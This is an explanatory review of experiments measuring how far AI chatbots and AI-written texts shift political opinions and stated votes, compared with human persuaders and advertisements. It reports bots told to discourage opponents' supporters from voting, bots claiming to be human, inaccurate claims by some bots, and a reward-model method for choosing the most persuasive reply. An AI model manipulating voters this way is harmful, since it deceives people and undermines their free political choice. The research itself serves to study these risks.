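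The film in the table moved opinion more than any of Bai and colleagues' texts, but Chen and colleagues chose it because an earlier study had found it unusually persuasive. Ordinary campaign advertisements can also have large effects when they are about a policy. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage moved opinion slightly more than the chatbots did. The early AI texts therefore don't look strong compared with what people already produce.

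If AI only matches human writers, its main advantage is cost. Goldstein and colleagues point out that with AI, a propagandist who barely speaks the target language could produce many articles making the same point in different words, which would look more like independent opinion and be harder to detect. AI could also tailor each text to its reader, but Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

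### Why a persuasive-looking text may not persuade

Some researchers ask readers how convincing a text is instead of measuring whether it changes their opinions. This is easier, because each reader answers once and no control group is needed, but a text's rating can differ from its effect on opinion. Suppose 100 people read a text on a policy that 80 of them already support. Only those 80 call it convincing, and nobody changes their mind. A blunter text annoys many of the supporters, so only 40 of the 100 readers call it convincing, but it wins over 10 of the 20 opponents and loses no supporters. The second text raises support by 10 percentage points, despite having half the rating of the first.

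Readers tend to rate an argument highly if they agree with it, like the style or trust the author, even if it doesn't change their opinion. Bai and colleagues are less dismissive of ratings than Chen and colleagues. They accept that liking a message and being persuaded by it often go together, but note that making a message more likeable doesn't necessarily change more minds.

The early experiments contain some direct evidence of this gap between how people judge a message and how much it persuades. Only 38.7% of Goldstein and colleagues' respondents thought the original propaganda trustworthy, yet it nearly doubled the share who agreed with its claims. Bai and colleagues asked 300 people to read five AI messages each and choose the one most likely to persuade. The chosen messages outperformed unselected ones by about 0.9 points, with an interval from roughly zero to 1.9, so people can apparently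 predict what will persuade others, but only slightly. AI judges did no better. When Anthropic's researchers had models score the arguments, the scores did not correlate well with the results from human readers.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote the text

Labeling a text as AI-generated can lower readers' ratings of it without reducing its effect on their opinions. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, partly in the hope that readers will be more careful with it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, lists several experiments in which people thought less of a text or its source once they knew that an AI was responsible. In one, participants rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to follow its advice.

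Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured opinions directly. In 2024 they recruited 1,601 Americans and gave each an AI-written message, with factual errors corrected by hand, on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others were told that a human policy expert had, and a third group saw no label. Around 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

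Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale after participants read the messages. This is not a persuasion effect, because there was no control group to subtract. Comparing the labels is fairer, because each group read the same texts. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label might therefore have reduced the messages' effect by a point or two, but it clearly did not cancel most of it.

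Attributing a message to a human expert may have made it slightly more persuasive. Participants who were told that a human expert had written the message moved about 1 point more than those who saw the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who hadn't believed their label, the difference grew to 1.8 points and was close to statistically significant. Among older participants, it was about 3 points and significant. But a labelling law would mostly add labels to text that would otherwise have none, so the relevant comparison is with unlabelled text.

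These results apply to arguments on unfamiliar subjects, with a label that called the AI an expert. A plainer or more sceptical label might have a larger effect. Labels also seem to affect other kinds of content differently. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is plausible because a picture persuades mainly as evidence that something happened, and a reader who learns that it is artificial loses that evidence, while an argument contains the same reasons whoever wrote it. Labels can still make text less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label weakened corrections of health misinformation, although strong arguments partly offset the effect.

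### Pooling the studies

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. Overall, AI was as persuasive as people. AI changed intentions less than people did, but its effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour were no different. However, "AI" here covered much more than language models. According to a summary by CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, the persuaders included smart speakers, robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors. The result is therefore better evidence of how people respond to machines in general than of how well a language model can argue.

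*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel in December 2025, covers only experiments that compared a language model directly with human persuaders. Its seven studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates of the difference. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2. In another version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, which has eight studies, the difference was 0.01.

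Although the average difference was near zero, about 76% of the variation among the 12 estimates was more than chance would produce, so the models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. The average also doesn't measure how persuasive either side was, since the difference would be zero if neither persuaded anyone. It doesn't independently confirm the experiments above, because five of the 12 estimates come from Bai, Goldstein, Chen and their colleagues. Two others, from a study of vaccine messages, rely on ratings of how effective the messages seemed.

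Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel tried to explain the variation between studies by the language model, the subject and whether participants could reply. None of these made a significant difference on its own. Together they appeared to account for 82% of the variation, but this analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 data points. It also found GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 more persuasive than the GPT-4 models, the reverse of the simple comparison. The researchers warn that the analysis may be overfitted, which means that it may reflect chance features of these particular studies.

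They also added the studies one at a time in order of date. The early ones leaned towards human persuaders, and the later ones brought the average difference to about zero. The models may have caught up, but the later studies also tended to let participants talk with the AI, and seven studies are too few to tell whether the change came from better models or from the conversational format.

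## Effects of conversations with AI on political views

Unlike a fixed text, a chatbot can ask people what they think, answer their objections and keep talking for as long as they are willing. In experiments, the average effects of these conversations range from about 1.5 to nearly 15 points on a 0–100 scale, and much of the difference depends on the subject. Conversations about policies moved opinion much further than those about well-known presidential candidates, a pattern also found in human campaigns.

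### The American presidential race

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested persuasive chatbots during three national elections, beginning with the American one. They recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose that day. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group which policy issue mattered most to them, and asked the rest which personal quality in a candidate mattered most.

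Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a bot about that issue or quality. The bot argued for either Harris or Trump, chosen at random. The chats lasted roughly six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The bots were instructed to be respectful and factual, to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote, and to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Afterwards they answered the same questions again.

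According to The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Trump bot's effect was 2.3 points. She was describing conversations about policy issues, which had larger effects than those about personal qualities. That may explain the difference, although both accounts give 3.9 points for the pro-Harris bot.

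News reports described the 3.9-point effect as about four times that of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage because 3.9 points is the effect of the stronger bot on voters who opposed its candidate, while the usual figures for advertisements are averages over everyone who watched.

A fairer comparison uses all the participants and, because nobody in this experiment had a neutral conversation, compares the two randomly assigned groups with each other. After the chats, people who had talked to the pro-Trump bot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris bot, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.7. That gap is the sum of the two bots' effects. The average bot in the American experiment moved its audience by half as much, about 1.4 points, compared with about 1 point for a presidential advertisement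 in a survey experiment.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in *Scientific American*'s "AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion" that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements. His claim that the effect is not huge holds up better than his comparison with advertisements when the effect is measured per bot across all participants.

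Arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about character. The regression in Lin and colleagues implies a gap between the two groups of about 3.8 points for conversations about an issue and about 2 points for conversations about a personal quality. This is probably because a voter may not know a candidate's plan for housing costs, while nearly all Americans already had an opinion about Donald Trump's character by September 2024.

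People's stated vote choices changed by similar amounts. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris bot than after talking to the pro-Trump bot. The share who said they would vote for Trump was 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump bot than after talking to the pro-Harris bot. These differences partly address a concern raised by a referee in the journal's published reviews, that people might only concede a little, moving from 100 to 98 without any chance of voting differently (*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025)).

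Part of the change in stated vote may have come from turnout, though. Supporters who talked to their own candidate's bot rated their likelihood of voting higher than those who talked to the opponent's bot, by 2.2 points among Trump's supporters and 2.1 among Harris's. These gains came mostly from people who weren't already certain to vote. Both bots were instructed to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but neither measurably did. Lin and colleagues suggest that the bots mainly persuaded opponents and mobilised supporters, and that both effects contributed to the changes in stated vote.

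The conversations had no detectable effect on how participants felt about the parties. When Lin and colleagues asked about Democrats and Republicans, the two groups' answers differed by 0.3 points or less, which could easily be chance. The conversations did move some voters slightly between the two candidates, and about a third of that shift remained a month later.

### Canada and Poland

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' national elections in 2025. In Canada, the bots argued for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland, they argued for the presidential candidates Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Every conversation was about the policy issue the participant cared about most. Some bots were restricted, for example by a ban on using facts, and the figures below exclude them.

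| Election | Gap in preference between the two bots' audiences (0–100 scale) | 95% interval | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) described the Canadian and Polish results as shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters. The 10 points in the table are the gap between participants who talked to bots supporting opposing candidates. In both countries, the average participant had moved about 5 points towards the bot's candidate after the conversation. Opponents of that candidate may have moved further, since they had more room to move.

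Five points per bot is still several times the effect of an American presidential advertisement, and the bots also changed how people said they would vote. When Lin and colleagues asked Polish participants about a second-round run-off between the two candidates, the gaps grew to 11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. The bots had less effect on turnout. In Canada they did not measurably change how likely their own candidate's supporters were to vote, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would.

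In an exploratory analysis, the views of Canadians who trusted AI more shifted further, and those of older Poles shifted less than those of younger ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the bots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country.

### Why Americans moved less

Lin and colleagues argued in reply to the referees that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and somewhat less about Harris, so more facts could change little. This agrees with Broockman and Kalla's finding from the 2020 election that voters respond more to information about candidates they know less well. It would also explain why the pro-Harris bot did better than the pro-Trump one, since it could tell people more that they hadn't heard. Consistent with this explanation, Rand's team found that people who knew less about politics were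 the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American.

The topic of the conversations explains a little of the difference. Half of the Americans discussed personal qualities, while all the Canadians and Poles discussed policy. But even the Americans who discussed policy ended up about 3.8 points apart, less than half the gap in the other two countries.

Another possible explanation for the contrast between the countries is polarisation. One referee asked whether it and the number of parties might matter. Lin and colleagues' data can't separate these factors from prior knowledge, because they cover only three elections and the countries differ in all of these respects. The choice of AI model is a less likely cause. In Canada, bots built on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not differ measurably in their effects.

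Of these explanations, prior knowledge has the most support from outside the study, since it also accounts for the results of human campaigns. If it is correct, the American figure is the better guide to a contest between two famous candidates, and the Canadian and Polish figures are better guides to contests where voters know less about the candidates.

Vargiu and Nai, who were also among the paper's referees, raised a different problem with the American experiment. Its 0–100 scale, like the Canadian and Polish ones, puts one candidate at each end, so a person who moves from 80 to 75 may have come to like one candidate more or the other less. The scale therefore can't distinguish a bot that wins people over to a candidate from one that makes them dislike the opponent. This hardly matters for predicting a two-way vote, but it does matter for knowing whether AI changed what people want.

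### A ballot question on psychedelic drugs

In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a policy, in an experiment with 501 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate some psychedelic substances. This time there was a control group, at least for those with firm views.

Among strong opponents of legalisation, support was 14.8 points higher on a 0–100 scale for those who talked to a bot arguing for it than for the control group. Among strong supporters, support was 5.6 points lower for those who talked to a bot arguing against it than for the control group. The researchers randomly assigned people with views in between to a bot arguing for or against legalisation, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart, an average of about 11 points per bot.

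These groups were small. Only 99 people were strong opponents, and the interval for the effect on them runs from 6 to nearly 24 points. Even the bottom of that range is above the 3.9 points by which likely Trump voters moved towards Harris. The same research team, using similar bots in the same election season, shifted views on an unfamiliar policy several times as far as views on the presidential candidates.

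Strong opponents also became 7.6 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general, but their views on cannabis did not measurably change. Most people in Massachusetts have had years to make up their minds about cannabis, which has been legal there since 2016. Psychedelics were a newer issue, and few voters had a party line to follow on them.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

None of Lin and colleagues' experiments included a human persuader. They compared their chatbots with advertisements that other researchers had tested on other people, which is a weak test because some samples are easier to persuade than others. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and advertisements in the same experiments, with 10,417 total participants, and found that the chatbots were no more persuasive than the advertisements.

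The researchers tried to make the chatbot persuasive. Its instructions drew on the training materials for the long doorstep conversations that Broockman and Kalla had studied. They told it to listen, build rapport by showing vulnerability, acknowledge people's feelings, answer their likely objections and use simple language. Over the conversation, the median chatbot wrote 258 words and the median participant wrote about 100.

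In the first experiment, on benefits for undocumented immigrants, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's film moved it by 0.349. Both effects equal about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. Half of the chatbot users talked to a bot that claimed to be human, which made no difference to how much their opinions moved.

That unusually persuasive film may have been too demanding a comparison. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared ordinary campaign advertisements with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The advertisements moved average opinion about 1.5 points more than the model did on a 0–100 scale, and the two raised the share of supporters by practically the same amount.

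### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, published in March 2026 by three members of that team, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. This time the chatbots were more persuasive than a short video of a human advocate. In August 2025, four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

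The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault made the human-made video advertisement appear as a blank page, so the researchers used its effect from their earlier paper, where it raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 9.7 percentage points. They adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, which reduced the effect to 5.9 points, compared with an average of 13.6 for the chatbots. The adjustment accounts for about half of the chatbots' lead.

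The table compares the chatbots' results on these two policies with those from the earlier paper. All figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people who agree with the side being argued.

| Persuader | College fees for undocumented immigrants | Against a higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, earlier paper | 20.3 | 12.5 |
| Four newer models, August 2025 | 20.3 | 13.6 |
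| Human video, August 2025 | 13.5 | 5.9 (borrowed and adjusted) |

The researchers conclude that recent gains in the models' general ability made them much more persuasive, but their own figures make this less certain. The newer chatbots raised support by almost exactly as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, while the human benchmark fell. Perhaps the new participants were harder to persuade, in which case chatbots that matched the old results must have improved. The adjustment to the minimum wage advertisement supports this explanation. Or the short immigration video may have been less persuasive than the advertisements in the earlier paper. The experiment didn't test old and new models on the same participants, which would have settled the question.

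The newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words over seven turns, compared with 281 words over five turns for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human videos were no longer than the earlier advertisements. The earlier prompts had the chatbot copy doorstep canvassers, whereas half of the newer chatbots got no advice on how to persuade and half were told to rely on information. The models, the amount of text and the style of persuasion therefore all changed between the two papers, and any of these changes could have given the chatbots an edge over a 60-second video.

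A second test in November 2025, with 6,157 people, included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 but no human persuader. Each bot argued against whatever the participant already believed about the policy. Support for the bot's side rose by 18.7 percentage points for Claude, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini and 11.8 for Grok. Claude was also the most persuasive model in August, and Grok was at or near the bottom. The differences between companies' models therefore seem real, though they are smaller than the differences between subjects.

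All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side of an issue than for the conservative side. Claude's effect was 26.2 percentage points for the liberal side and 11.8 for the conservative side. This doesn't show that the models are better at liberal arguments, because different people heard each side. Those who heard the liberal case had started out opposed to it, and they may have been easier to move.

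### AI against human persuaders

A chatbot may persuade people more than an advertisement does only because it can reply to them. Hackenburg and colleagues removed that advantage by comparing AI models with people in the same kind of conversation. In three opinion studies between October 2025 and May 2026, British participants had a typed conversation about one of ten policies with either an AI model or a person, and were not told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

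To give the humans every chance against the AI, the researchers held a tournament before the first study and invited the top tenth back to compete with it. In the tournament, 1,154 people competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. For comparison, the researchers recruited 132 ordinary Prolific workers, who earned £12 an hour and a £10 bonus if they were among the most persuasive tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the policies they expected to argue best and paid them to research those policies. They also hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best persuaders in most of these groups could win up to £1,000.

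| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points on a 0–100 scale) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Policies a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

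The AI's own effect averaged 13.9 points in the first two studies. The leads in the first four rows imply a slightly smaller effect, about 12.9 points, because they come from an analysis that pools all three studies. The last lead compares the AI with the coached debaters in the debaters' own study.

During coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's views, and see what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved by only about 1 point over their earlier performance, which could be due to chance.

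Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, since an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. The most persuasive, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, and none outperformed the AI. The AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy, at 8.7 points for a participant a quarter of the way up the range of starting views and 3.7 points for one three-quarters of the way up. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

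Unlike the AI, the human persuaders in 71% of conversations reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, so the humans' style doesn't seem to explain why they were less persuasive than the AI.

In an earlier study, *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, Schoenegger and colleagues found that a language model was more persuasive than ordinary people who were paid to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their laypeople on the same terms. Schoenegger's team linked part of the model's advantage to emphatic language, but that explanation doesn't carry over to the British studies, where the AI models used fewer emphatic words than the humans and were still more persuasive.

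### What the contest leaves out

The format favoured the AI because everyone had to type, which slows people down in a way that speaking in a debating hall or on a doorstep does not. The humans also could not paste in prepared answers or begin writing while they waited for a reply. An elite debater needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

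The canvassers were the furthest from their usual work, which is raising money for charities in person, where their faces and voices help them. Their 6.9 points are therefore weak evidence of what a good canvasser achieves at the door. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech, but they cite recent studies in which video added only a little to the effect of text, which makes it less likely that the text format explains the whole lead.

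All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to. A friend or a family doctor may be persuasive in ways that a debater or a chatbot can't. But in text conversations about policy between strangers, the AI was clearly more persuasive than people, even skilled persuaders. It kept part of its lead months later, though both effects had shrunk a great deal, and it did better than canvassers at raising small donations.

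### How much the setting explains

The laypeople are more useful than the champions for comparing AI with political campaigns. They had no training or preparation and little money at stake, yet they moved opinion by 4.7 points, roughly four to six times the effect of a presidential advertisement in a survey experiment. Campaign contact late in a general election has close to no effect on votes.

Random Prolific workers are unlikely to be better persuaders than the professionals who make campaign advertisements. But the workers had partners who had agreed to talk, long and attentive exchanges, and a policy on which people are willing to change their minds. Comparing the AI's 13 points directly with the minimal effects of campaigns attributes the effects of all these advantages to the AI.

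An untrained person in the same chat would have achieved roughly 4.7 of the AI's 12.9 points, a little over a third, so the AI adds about 8.2. An elite debater would have achieved nearly two-thirds, so the AI adds only about 4.6. How much the AI adds therefore depends on whom it would replace. A campaign that has only volunteers gains more from AI than one that can hire champion debaters, and a campaign that could not have staffed the conversations at all gains the full 12.9 points.

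The experiments with advertisements support the same conclusion. In August 2025, a video of under a minute raised support for in-state college fees by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The video had about two-thirds of the chatbots' effect when people had to watch it and the subject was a policy.

Conversation seems to have helped people less than it helped AI. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, single texts by laypeople moved opinion by 2.4 and 3.4 points, not far below the 4.7 that laypeople achieved in conversation. Texts by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved it about as much as the human texts, but newer models in conversation moved it by about 13 points. These studies covered different policies, countries and models, so we can't tell how much of that increase comes from better models and how much from the chance to reply.

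The topic affects persuasion at least as much as whether the persuader is an AI or a person. On British policies, AI shifted views by 12.9 points and untrained people by 4.7, a less than threefold difference. In the American presidential race, AI's effect was about 1.4 points, roughly a ninth of its effect on British policies. The American chats were shorter and used older models, but these differences are unlikely to account for a ninefold drop. Lin and colleagues' results on psychedelics, from the same autumn as their presidential experiment, were about eight times as large per bot among people without firm views.

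None of these experiments compares AI with a human persuader on the choice between candidates. The nearest comparison is with the door-to-door canvassers of 2016, who did not measurably change voters' choice between a Democrat and a Republican in the last two months of the campaign. The chatbots tested in the United States in 2024 moved preferences slightly, but they talked to paid participants who answered a few minutes after the chat, while researchers surveyed the canvassed voters later. Given these differences, a gap of a point or two can't show that AI is better than a person at changing how people vote for president.

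## What makes AI more persuasive: model size, training, personalisation and volume of facts

Some chatbots move opinion much further than others. In the British experiments of 2025, a small open model moved it by about 6 points on a 0–100 scale, and the best combination of model, training and instructions moved it by about 16. Hackenburg and colleagues designed the experiments to find out why. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each person discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models.

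The researchers randomised which model each participant talked to, which of eight persuasion strategies the model was told to follow, and whether it received information about the participant. In the later experiments, they also randomised whether the model had extra training in persuasion. This let them estimate how much each factor adds. The participants were volunteers from Prolific rather than a cross-section of the country, but weighting them to match the census by age, sex and education barely changed the results.

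### Model size

Model size here means the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Developers have made models more capable largely by increasing this amount, so one might expect larger models to persuade better too.

Larger models write single messages that are only slightly more persuasive than those of much smaller models. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* reports an experiment with 25,982 participants, in which 24 models of very different sizes wrote 720 messages on 10 American political issues. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so a model that already does both would gain little from being larger.

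The effect of model size is hard to isolate because companies also train their models differently. In the published version of the study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), the researchers dealt with this by giving all the open models the same training in following instructions. They then compared these with two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. They tested only one-off exposure to a written message, so the result may not hold for dialogue.

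Size matters more in conversation. Across 17 models in the 2025 British experiments, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points to the persuasion effect, with an interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The smallest model had half a billion parameters. The largest, Grok 3, used about 64,000 times as much computation, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. The trend implies a difference of 7 to 8 points between the two. Returns diminish, because each additional 1.59 points takes ten times as much computation. A model trained with 100 times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would gain only about 3 points.

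The estimate is most certain for the open models, which the researchers had given identical conversational training. Among these, each tenfold increase in estimated computation added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained with their own undisclosed methods, it added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 moved opinion by 10.5 and 9.1 points, less than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.8), although their estimated computation was 5 to 12 times greater.

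Larger models may have a bigger advantage in conversation than in single messages because a chatbot has to answer objections it couldn't prepare for and find relevant facts as it goes. This is a guess, since nobody ran both tests on the same issues with the same range of models.

### Training and instructions

Post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, can affect persuasiveness more than size does. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o had about the same estimated size but different post-training. In a direct comparison, the later version moved opinion by 3.5 points more, about as much as the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI's methods aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible or whether the company was aiming for persuasiveness.

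Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models directly for persuasion, using records of earlier conversations and of how far each participant's opinion had moved. In one method, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The more successful method used a second model, known as a reward model, to choose what the chatbot would say:

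1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation up to any point, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
2. When a new participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies instead of one.
3. The reward model scored every reply.
4. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score, and the process started again with their next message.

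The gain from this procedure depends on how much the replies differ in persuasiveness. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model judges it perfectly, the best of 12 replies will be, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Going from 12 replies to 20 therefore increases the gain by only about 15%, whereas halving the differences between replies halves it.

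That may be why the method helped some models much more than others. On two open models from Meta, it added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. On models that companies had already trained extensively, it added about 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that company models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

The smaller of Meta's models gained the most in practical terms. In Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of this size can run on a laptop, where no company can monitor how they are used. To copy the method, a campaign or foreign government would still need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions it had measured, and these are probably harder to get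 than computing power. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, withholds most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments from outsiders, partly because Hackenburg and colleagues think others could use them to train persuasive models.

Prompting a chatbot takes far fewer resources than training it. The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight prompts, and the most effective told it to present many facts and pieces of evidence. This prompt moved opinion by 2.3 points more than simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. The next best prompt added 1.4 points. Two prompts did worse than the plain instruction. One asked for moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds. The other was based on deep canvassing, a method of listening before arguing that had reduced prejudice when canvassers used it door to door in the United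 States. People may find a machine's sympathy less convincing than a person's, so these results apply to chatbots using the methods, not to humans using them.

### Personalisation

Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns personalisation, which means using information about a person to tailor a message to them. Experiments on personalisation have produced seemingly contradictory results.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested political messages that GPT-4 wrote for each participant in real time, using data about that person. The messages were persuasive, but not measurably more so than messages written without the data. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

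In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive than people in debates. Nine hundred participants had short online debates with a human or with GPT-4, and some opponents were given personal details about the participant, such as demographic characteristics. When the AI and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

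That comparison is with human opponents who had no personal information, so it mixes the effect of personalisation with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but withdrew the claim after finding a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds of greater agreement, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so personalisation may have had a large effect in that experiment or none.

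The 2025 British experiments were large enough to measure a small effect from personalisation. Researchers gave some chatbots each participant's initial rating of the policy and their written reasons for it. In other versions, the training conversations or the reward model also included details such as age, ideology and party. On average, these methods added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and none added more than 1 point.

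| What changed | Gain (points on a 0–100 scale) | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, two open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, company models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The small size of this gain explains most of the disagreement between studies. If opinions after a conversation vary by 15 points around what earlier answers would predict, an experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people spread over 12 conditions. Studies of that size will usually miss the effect, and those that report a significant result will tend to exaggerate it.

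The kind of information used to tailor messages may also matter. Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic data, but *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to psychological traits, such as personality and moral values, in marketing, politics and health. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also reports that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that better models or other methods might find an advantage, and said they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. The British experiments partly address this objection, because a person's own reasons for an opinion should be at least as useful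 to a persuader as their age or sex, but they didn't test personality profiles.

Personalisation works only if different people respond best to different messages. Coppock and colleagues found little variation of this kind in their tests of presidential advertisements, and the small gain from personalisation in the British experiments fits with that. The comparison group also already had a little personalisation, because every chatbot gets some information about a person from their replies.

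### Claim density

To find out why the information prompt worked best, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. As a check, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87).

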